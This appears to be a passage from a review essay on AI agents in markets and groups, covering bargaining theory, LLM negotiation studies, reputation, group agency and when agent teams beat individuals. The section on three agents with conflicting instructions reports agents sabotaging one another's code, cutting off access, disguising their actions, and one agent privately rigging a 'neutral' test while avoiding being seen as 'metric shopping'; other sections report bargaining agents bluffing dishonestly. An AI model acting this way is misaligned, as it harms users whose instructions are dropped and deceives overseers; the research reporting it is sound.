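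Without a subsidy, some good deals have to fail. For these same ranges, the halfway rule produces the highest average gain of any voluntary procedure, provided that each side bluffs in the way that serves it best. The supplier then asks for two thirds of its cost plus $250, and the insurer offers two thirds of its limit plus about $83. A trade happens only if the limit exceeds the cost by at least $250. In the oxygen case, the supplier asks for $450 and the insurer offers about $417, so there is no deal. Only about 56% of worthwhile deals go through, but they provide about 84% of the possible gain, because the missed deals are the ones with the smallest gains.

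The theorem applies only when the ranges of possible costs and limits overlap. If everyone knows that the supplier's cost is below $350 and the insurer's limit is above $450, a fixed price of $400 always works. The cost and limit must also be able to fall anywhere within their ranges. If the cost can only be $100 or $400 and the limit can only be $0 or $300, a fixed price of $200 allows every worthwhile deal.

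The theorem also assumes that the two figures are independent and that both parties care only about their average gain. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough. They also cite earlier proofs that the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A regional exchange with dozens of suppliers should therefore miss fewer good deals than private talks between two agents, whichever models the agents run.

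### How language models bargain

The theorem is about parties that bluff exactly as much as benefits them. Language models also bluff, but less skilfully. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents trade groceries under a halfway rule, with several rounds of offers and messages. In one exchange, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice offered it at $1.95 and called that a "fair price".

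The five models still closed at least 97.5% of their deals. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because every buyer's range lay entirely above the seller's. An agent that knew the other side's limit usually got the worse price, because it made softer opening offers and conceded more. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to maximise its own profit, it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. Training a buyer and a seller together reduced their total gain.

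*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested the theorem more closely by using overlapping ranges. A third of its 15,000 negotiations had no worthwhile deal available. The five models, all designed in 2025 or earlier, closed between 86% and 98% of the worthwhile deals, but some also closed deals they should have refused. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of cases, which left the seller's principal worse off than having no agent.

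More capable models accept money-losing contracts less often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply negotiations among nine models, with the buyer knowing more about demand than the seller. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group in none. A firm that uses a cheap model could add a simple check that blocks any contract below cost, but this wouldn't affect how the two sides share the gain, which depended partly on whose model each side used.

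Private information causes the trouble in the theorem, but full disclosure can also make agents miss gains from trade. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested disclosure on ten models, including several released this year. In one market, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. When the agents knew only how the others' costs and values ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gain. When they knew the exact figures, they achieved 64.1%. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With exact figures the agents demanded more, so some buyers' bids no longer reached sellers' asking prices. In the oxygen case, an insurer's agent that sees the $300 cost might bid $310, while a supplier's agent that sees the $500 limit asks for $490.

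Disclosure helped in some other settings. In a bartering game where the agents could talk, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 72.1% of the possible gain to 85.6% when it learned the other side's exact values. A compromise is to tell both agents only that a worthwhile deal exists. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in two-party bargaining, scoring an even split as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. Grok 4.7 scored 0.71 with this hint and 0.17 with the exact figures, while GPT-6 Sol scored 0.71 with the hint and 0.83 with the exact figures. The experimenters could give accurate hints because they had set the costs and values. A real mediator would have to ask the supplier and the insurer, who could exaggerate to the mediator as they do to each other.

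### Reputation and binding commitment

Agents that agree on a price may still cheat. Suppose the insurer pays the $400 in advance. A supplier that delivers makes a profit of $100, while one that keeps the money and delivers nothing makes $400. Reputation can make delivery the better choice if a supplier that cheats would lose future orders. Let *d* be the probability that each order leads to another with the same profit. An honest supplier then expects to earn 100/(1 − *d*) dollars, which reaches $400 when *d* is 0.75. So reputation encourages honesty only if the parties expect enough future business. It gives little protection in a one-off deal, or against a supplier that can come back under a new name.

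Agents can also misjudge a reputation. In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues added invented awards and customer reviews to some businesses' descriptions. This barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two small open models sent these businesses more of their payments. Even an AI agent's spotless record may be out of date, because its owner can quickly replace the model behind it.

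Binding commitment relies on enforcement instead. Something penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible, so others can count on the promised action. For example, the insurer could place the $400 with a third party, who would release it when the hospital confirmed delivery. This protects both sides only against what the terms cover. If the contract requires only "oxygen equipment", delivery of a concentrator alone would be enough to release the money.

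Software can enforce some commitments by itself. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction format, each bidder first sends a coded fingerprint of its bid, then reveals the bid after the deadline. A bidder that changed its bid in between would be caught, because the new bid wouldn't match the fingerprint. Agents also need to know which statements are binding. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents one tool for formal offers and another for conversation, so an insurer's agent could write that $400 might be possible without committing anyone to pay it.

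### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) observes that agents today enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". It also describes an experiment on what agents do when their instructions conflict and nobody has given them a way to resolve the conflict.

Anthropic set up three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held an application's server program, written in Python. Each agent was told to rewrite that program in a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

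With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised what they were doing. Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and others ended when all but one agent gave up or all three accepted a truce. Some did not end within the four hours. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

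Anthropic is cautious about concluding from these figures that capability brings cooperation, because agents running Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the others out before they reversed this and made peace. The skills that help an agent finish a migration also help it shut out its rivals sooner. In the runs that went well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They then removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that cooperation depends on whether a model regularly considers what others are trying to do, and it treats that habit as separate from technical skill.

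Agents that eventually reach a truce can still cause harm before they do. If the shared system had handled a hospital's equipment orders, an hour's lockout might have delayed several discharges, even in a run that counts as peaceful. But agents from separate companies would rarely have this much control over a shared machine, and they would often run different models. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents may treat a rival than of how often such fights will occur.

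In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents came up with their own solution and agreed to hold a tournament in which the best-performing language would win the codebase. This solved the coordination problem rather well, since the agents chose a measurable test in advance and accepted the result. But the Rust agent had looked for a test that would seem neutral and would probably favour Rust, and its private reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the codebase and dropped their users' instructions, although none of the users had agreed to a tournament.

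## What would make a network of agents collectively intelligent?

Agents can cooperate without gaining anything from it. The three coding agents that ended their fight with a tournament cooperated, but each would probably have finished sooner with its own copy of the program. A network is collectively intelligent only if its agents do better together than apart. Researchers disagree about what "better" should mean, and a network can meet one definition but not another.

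### A general ability across tasks

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, negotiations and similar tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.28. Woolley and colleagues analysed the scores with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores. One factor, which they called *c* for collective intelligence, explained 43% of the variation in scores, and the next explained only 18%.

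A group's *c* predicted how well it later played checkers against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), while its members' average and highest individual intelligence did not. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, and a lower *c* if a few people did most of the talking. A second study of 152 groups gave similar results.

Other psychologists doubt that *c* exists. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) argued that the factor was too weakly related to some of the tasks, and that differences in members' effort and ability might have inflated the correlations. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied that the data did not support this. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found that *c* correlated at only 0.26 with performance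 on other group tasks, half the figure from the checkers game. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) found two factors instead of one, but in only 29 groups. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley analysed 22 studies and now favour a general factor with three components: memory, attention and reasoning. These appear to be the same 22 studies that Rowe, Hattie and Munro had criticised as selective, because all of them used one online test battery and the set excluded other teams' published work.

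The dispute over whether groups that communicate by text show a common factor matters most for AI agents, which mainly communicate in writing. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports no such factor among groups that used a text-based online tool, while *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014) reports one in both online and face-to-face groups.

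*Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 108 groups of language-model agents, which took tests of common sense, mathematics, games, coding and writing. One factor explained 66.3% of the variation in their scores, more than in human groups. The best predictor of a group's score was whether its more capable agents also had the most connections to other agents. One group scored about 10% higher than another that included a stronger model and cost 75% more to run. The models were old and small, and some of the tasks overlapped. Scores in mathematics and coding had a correlation of 0.85, while scores in games and writing had a correlation of only 0.09.

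By this definition, a group succeeds if it is good at many things, which is useful to know about a permanent team. But *c* only ranks groups against one another, so a study could find a strong *c* even if every group in it did worse than its best member would have done alone. *c* is also hard to apply to an open network that assembles a new team for every job, because there is no fixed group to test.

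### Better than the best member

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a group as collectively intelligent on a task *x* only if it achieves more than its best member would alone, that is, more than the largest *f*ᵢ(*x*), where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is what agent *i* achieves by itself. The group must also do this without a predefined hierarchy or protocol, because the study tested whether intelligence would arise by itself on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (it did not). This second condition suits that question but is too strict for institutions. If a regional medical exchange improved its orders by assigning each agent a role, patients would benefit just as much as if the agents had organized themselves.

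How well a group appears to perform depends greatly on whether it is compared with its best member or its average one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the first set of questions, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, clearly better than the models' average of about 68% but almost the same as the best model's 71.8%. On two other sets, the best model beat the vote by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

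However, someone who needed an answer might not have known in advance which model to trust, since Qwen3-32B was best on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. A vote offers some protection against choosing a weaker model. Comparing the vote with the best member in hindsight ignores that benefit, and it also ignores that nine models use far more computation than one.

### Better than independent agents at equal cost

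In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose dividing a group's performance by the best a single agent can achieve with the same resources. A ratio above 1 would mean the collaboration itself had helped. The single agent's best performance is hard to determine because one agent can use a large budget in many ways, such as making several attempts and checking each one.

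*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses three increasingly demanding comparisons, which it calls the *equal-budget ladder*. The first step is to count the tokens (pieces of words) that the group's agents write while working on a task, and divide by the average number that one agent writes when it works alone. The result, *n*, is the number of independent agents that could work on the task using the same total number of tokens. If four agents use as many tokens discussing a problem as ten agents would use working alone, the fair comparison is with ten independent agents.

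Suppose that *n* is 5 and that an agent working alone has a 20% chance of answering correctly. The three levels are then:

| Level | What the group must beat | Accuracy to beat in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One independent agent | 20% |
| 2 | The majority vote of *n* independent agents | 6% if all wrong agents give the same answer, more if they differ |
| 3 | The chance that at least one of *n* independent agents is right | 67% |

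In this case the second level is easier to reach than the first, because voting lowers accuracy when most voters are wrong. He and colleagues therefore test the levels in order, so a group that beats the vote but not a single agent gets no credit.

The figure for level 3 is the chance that at least one of *n* independent agents is right. If each agent is right with probability *p*, all *n* are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 5, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

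No method of choosing among the five answers can score above 67%, because 33% of the time none of them is right. This limit applies to voting, to comparing the agents' stated confidence and to a perfect judge, who would reach exactly 67%. If a group scores higher, its members must have produced right answers that they would not have produced separately.

The formula applies to one question at a time, so using it with the average *p* over many questions gives the wrong result. If each agent has a 40% chance of being right on half the questions and no chance on the rest, the average is still 20%, but at least one of five agents is right only 46% of the time. He and colleagues therefore calculate the chance for each question and then average the results.

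The ladder also takes into account the resources a group uses to talk. In the first example, a group that is right 70% of the time passes level 3 if it uses the same resources as five agents. If it needs the resources of six to reach the same accuracy, it fails, because the threshold rises to 74%. A group can therefore reach a higher level by answering more accurately or by talking less.

Level 3 is a demanding standard for everyday use, since it compares a group with a judge that always recognises a right answer. Some tasks do have such a judge. For example, a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. A medical diagnosis usually has no such check, so a hospital might reasonably want a group that only reaches level 2. The proof also covers only methods that pick one of the existing answers, which excludes averaging. If one agent estimates that a patient needs cylinders for six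 hours, another estimates ten, and the truth is eight, their average is right although neither agent is.

The ladder would need some adjustments before anyone could use it across institutions. In the experiments by He and colleagues, all members of a group run the same model, so a token costs the same whoever writes it. The hospital, the insurer and the supplier might run three models at very different prices, so money would probably be a better measure than tokens. Each independent agent in the comparison receives only one member's information, which suits the oxygen case well because the hospital can't simply hand its agent the insurer's files. But the ladder also needs a right answer, and the three companies might not agree on which order is right.

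### Why numbers help and when they stop helping

The classic argument for asking many agents is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose three voters choose between two options, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven voters this rises to 92%, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three voters and 25% with eleven.

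The size of the majority matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. The probability that the majority is right depends only on the difference in votes between the two sides, so an eight-to-six split is no better evidence than two advisers who agree. A network that reports only its final decision therefore leaves out information about how reliable that decision is.

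All these figures assume independence, and AI agents are often wrong on the same questions because they share a model or training data. The effect is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity, every estimate has variance *v* (a measure of its typical error), and every pair of estimates has correlation *r*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) includes the standard result for the variance of their average, which is (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v*/*m*. If we set the two equal, we get the *effective number* of agents:

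*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, so their average is only about as precise as that of three independent agents. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

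The effective number describes the precision of an average and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) derives a separate formula for three correlated voters. If each is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the majority is right about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for independent voters. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.96 among three language-model calls that produced trading signals, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

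Adding more agents to a vote eventually stops helping. Suppose that agents are right 80% of the time on ordinary questions but only 30% of the time on trick questions, which make up a fifth of the total. Each agent is then right 70% of the time on average. A vote of three agents is right 76% of the time and a vote of eleven about 81%, but a vote of a million is right only 80% of the time, because it gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every trick question wrong. *Odds Law* proves more generally that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

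Kohli's nine judges behaved much like this. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 effective votes. Independent judges with the same error rates would have scored about 94% on the first set of questions, but the real panel scored 72%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Part of this gap may come from the answer key, which was the majority view of 100 people on questions chosen partly because people disagree about them. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

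The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to use different models. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried several ways to make teams of small models less redundant, and only mixing models from different developers raised the limit on team performance. Kohli's panel used models from seven developers but still had barely two effective votes. A network of 100 hospitals could have even fewer if most of them bought their agents from the same company.

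Discussion can reduce independence further. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research in which people who saw one another's estimates gave more similar estimates, became more confident and made larger collective errors. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, a measure of agreement between agents on mathematics problems rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after debate. Agreement after a long discussion may therefore be weaker evidence for an answer than agreement among agents that never spoke.

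### What the members contribute

Voting and averaging pool *judgements*. They work best when every member understands the whole question and the members make different mistakes. A group whose members are already good can therefore rarely beat them at level 3 of the ladder. For example, if each of five agents has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will almost always be right.

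The situation is different when the *facts* are split among the members. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and the oxygen order is an example. If the three agents voted without sharing facts, the hospital's agent might choose a portable unit because it knows about the walking test, while the other two might choose the cheap concentrator that is in stock. The better plan would get no votes. More voters with the same partial facts would not help, but one message about the walking test might. He and colleagues show why a group can gain so much on such tasks. The chance that at least one of *n* independent agents is right is at most *n* times the chance that one agent is right. If one agent alone finds the right plan 2% of the time, five independent agents would find it at most 10% of the time, while a group that shares its facts could do far better.

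Members can also divide *labour*, as the processors in Smith's Contract Net did. In a task from He and colleagues, the answer is spread across more documents than any one agent can read. In one arrangement, three agents each read a share and a fourth combines their findings. Every agent could have opened any document, so the group's advantage is its capacity to read more of them. However, mistakes accumulate when each member does a different part of a job, because each added specialist is one more agent that can fail, while added voters can correct one another. If an order needs ten separate steps and each agent gets its step right 95% of the time, the whole order is right only about 60% of the time.

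Prices can let a network use its members' knowledge without any of them sharing it, as Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week, and according to Hayek, no central planner could collect it all in time. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world economise on it without learning what happened.

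Suppose a factory fire halves the supply of portable oxygen units. The price goes up, and hospitals whose patients can manage with cylinders switch to them, which leaves the portable units for patients who need them more. The hospitals' agents don't have to know about the fire or reveal any medical records. This makes prices attractive for a network whose members don't trust one another.

But a price is a single number, so the insurer's agent can't learn from it that this particular patient failed a walking test. A price also reflects only what somebody will pay for, so the patient's wish to visit her daughter affects the price of portable units only if she or her insurer will spend money on it. Hayek's argument also applies better to markets with many buyers and sellers than to the two-party bargaining that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. The ladder can't assess a market, because a market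 has no joint answer to mark as right or wrong, but economists can measure how much of the possible gain from trade it achieves.

### When is a network itself an agent?

Some networks make joint decisions and stick to them, as a company does. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when such a group counts as an agent in its own right. In their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and pursues those goals in light of its beliefs. A group can meet these conditions if its members' rules and habits give it reasonably consistent beliefs and goals, which is harder than it may seem.

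Suppose the three agents in the oxygen case agree to order a portable unit only if the patient needs one and the policy will pay. They then vote on each point:

| | Does she need a portable unit? | Will the policy pay? | Should we order one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurer's agent | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier's agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

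Each agent is consistent, but the group has decided that both conditions hold and that it should not order the unit. A more sophisticated voting rule would not solve this. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all members equally and decides every question in the same way.

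To be consistent, a group has to give up one of these conditions. For instance, the three agents could vote only on the first two questions and let the answers determine what they order. They would then order the portable unit, although two of the three were against it. List and Pettit see this as a reason to treat some groups as agents, because the group's position depends on its members' views but can differ from the majority's view on the same question.

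By this standard, a regional exchange might well be a group agent if it had goals of its own, kept a record of its joint decisions and corrected inconsistencies among them. Three agents that settle a single order and never meet again would not be a group agent, and neither would a market, even if its prices made good use of scattered knowledge. A committee that holds consistent views and acts on them reliably can be a group agent even if nearly all of those views are wrong.

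List and Pettit argue that a group agent can be held responsible for what it does, and that its members can be too. If the regional exchange sent the patient home with only a concentrator, she could therefore have a complaint against the exchange itself. If a market produced the same result, she could complain only about particular companies or about whoever set the market's rules.

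## When does a group of agents do better than its members?

A group can be consistent enough to count as an agent and still choose badly. Most experiments on how well groups choose use teams built by researchers, who pick the models, write all the instructions and know the right answer. These teams therefore work under easier conditions than agents from a hospital, an insurer and a supplier would.

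### When every agent sees the whole question

He and colleagues gave groups of small Qwen agents six sets of problems, including science questions, long documents and software bugs. Every agent saw the whole problem. Each group used one of three established methods: a debate in which agents exchange answers and reasons, a shared message board, or a coordinator that hands out subtasks. No method beat a majority vote among independent agents with the same token budget on any of the six sets. Four agents running a larger Qwen model debated graduate-level science questions and got 90% right. This was not reliably better than one agent working alone, although the debate used more than four times as many tokens.

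This is likely because agents learn little from each other's messages when they already have all the evidence. Debate can even hurt, because confident agents may outvote the only one with the right answer. A message board did beat the vote when a larger model reviewed the small agents' answers and picked one, but adding that model gave the group a stronger member.

Mixing different models in a team does not make debate better than voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models and found that three agents debating for three rounds did no better than a vote over nine separate answers from the same models.

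### When each agent holds different facts

Discussion has more to offer when the facts are split. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four agents choose between three places to send people in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. But each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

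- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right answer is North Hill, which people can still reach by road. Nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

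The agents could reason well enough once they had each other's facts, but they mostly failed to share them. When Li and colleagues made GPT-4.1 agents reveal everything in their first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Instructing agents to share everything was much less effective, with 46.7% accuracy on a smaller set of tasks. A short procedure worked better than the instruction. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then the agents summarised the evidence and voted. Three models scored below 18% without this procedure and between 73% and 80% with it.

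He and colleagues ran four Qwen3.8-27B agents on the same 65 tasks to compare what agents send one another. The last column gives the score a group must beat to reach the top level of the equal-budget ladder.

| What the agents exchanged | Correct | Cost, in independent agents | At least one independent agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on a message board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
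| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84% | 11.1 | 73% |
| Only their private facts | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |

The agents that forwarded only facts were the most accurate and used the fewest tokens. They even did slightly better than a single agent with all the facts and the same budget, which scored 94%. In a debate, agents send conclusions drawn from partial facts, and the agents that read them adopt these conclusions without getting the facts they lack. When agents attached comments to their facts, accuracy was 88%, because arguments could mislead even agents that had every fact.

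In the oxygen case, the hospital's agent should therefore send the result of the walking test before it recommends any equipment. But the agents in these experiments all had the same goal, and none lost anything by disclosing a fact. The insurer might lose money if its agent mentioned the rule about portable units, and the hospital can't reveal everything in a patient's file.

Stronger models may get better at sharing information without a special procedure. Anthropic had groups of four Claude agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, in 400 episodes per model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. The weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because they followed the evidence their members had in common, which pointed to the wrong option.

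On HiddenBench, more capable models did not reliably form better groups. Versions of GPT-5 did not do much better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so Anthropic's result may reflect a newer ability, though only one of Anthropic's models showed it. An exchange that admits agents of unknown quality would be safer with a rule that agents share facts first.

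Larger groups may need such a rule more. In HiddenBench, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, the larger groups had different tasks, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

### When agents organise themselves

He and colleagues also tested whether identical agents could find a good structure by themselves. Each agent could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent became a hub by collecting enough allowances to read every fact. Allowing these transfers raised the group's accuracy from 50% to 68%, and a planning round in which the agents could agree on roles raised it to 82%.

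The self-organised groups used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, and roughly two thirds of those tokens went to negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. When the experimenters appointed the hub, the group was right 86% of the time and used as many tokens as about 11 independent agents. The difference was much larger on the task whose answer was spread over many documents. Self-organised agents opened overlapping documents and scored 20%, while a group with three assigned readers scored 93%.

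Whether hubs formed also depended on the model. Agents running Qwen3.8-27B formed them in 34.5% of runs, those running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 4.5%, and those running GLM-4.5-Air never. Every group ran a single model, so the experiment didn't test whether a Qwen agent would give its allowance to a GLM agent. In a real network, a company might also object if its agent let a competitor's agent read everything and decide.

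### Dividing up the work

Splitting a job among agents improves results on some jobs and makes them much worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each configuration had the same tools, prompts and total computation. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied enormously.

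In a test of financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%. The work was easy to divide. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. But in a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent scored 56.8% and the worst team 17.0%. Each step in the game depends on the one before, and the teams spent much of their budget on messages about things that one agent could have looked up immediately.

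Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule was right in 15 of 16 test cases, though each case contained only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls it a practical rule for choosing a design rather than a universal principle. If the rule holds, better models will make teams less useful for many jobs that one agent can do alone. The study compared teams with a single agent but not with an equal-cost vote, so even the large gain in finance shows only that the team beat one agent, which is the first level of the ladder.

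The amount of communication also grows faster than the number of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for a job that takes one agent seven turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

Searching for software flaws seems ideal for a team, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. The team, running Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21. The team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, but the team still found more flaws per million tokens, about 9.9 compared with 3.2.

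Much of the remaining difference comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search particular parts of each project's core code, while the team could search anywhere. About half of the team's findings were outside the core. Within the core, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. The forum may still have helped, because agents in the team built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. To test this, Anthropic would need to run independent agents that could also search anywhere. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, and the independent agents found nine flaws that the team missed.

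Teams have more trouble when their members' work has to fit together. In another of Anthropic's experiments, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because their agents avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents were editing the same files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

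Anthropic did not report how well a single agent would have done. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* makes that comparison and reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

### Deciding whom to believe

Agents that share information also have to judge whether it is true. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict the honest ones, but nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Because the scouts followed scripts, the test measures one agent's judgement and not a group's.

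Telling agents to be more suspicious would not solve the problem. An agent that distrusts every dissenter would do well on the scout test, where the dissenter is lying, but badly on a hidden-profile task, where the dissenter may have the decisive fact. If only the supplier's agent reports a shortage of portable units, the others can't tell whether it is right by counting how many agents agree. They need a way to check the report, such as a stock record.

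### Better models or better organisation?

In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) compared the value of such checks with that of a stronger model. In one test, 16 cards each contained a clue to which of 12 answers was right. A group running a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, divided the cards among four agents, checked each agent's report against its cards and put the results in a shared table. It beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B by 58 percentage points, though the larger model had the same cards and number of calls, but no such procedure. The benefit depended on getting all the clues into the table. The group was right 26% of the time when it covered about 36% of the decisive clues, and always right when it covered all of them.

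In a second test, where several reports repeated the same wrong clue, a group of small models that checked reports against the original records beat the larger model by 68 points. In a related experiment, checking the content of reports and rejecting those the record didn't support scored 50 points higher than checking only their format.

Some of this organisation becomes unnecessary as models improve. Han also tested cases where the model could see all the raw information and the rules only helped to sort it, for instance by marking which of two records was newer. The rules did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and DeepSeek V3.2 a lot. A capable model can apparently do this sorting itself. But no model can use a walking test it has never seen, so rules that bring out facts from different organisations should stay useful for longer. Han's tests are artificial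 and small, with 50 trials for each main comparison and 10 for each of the stronger models.

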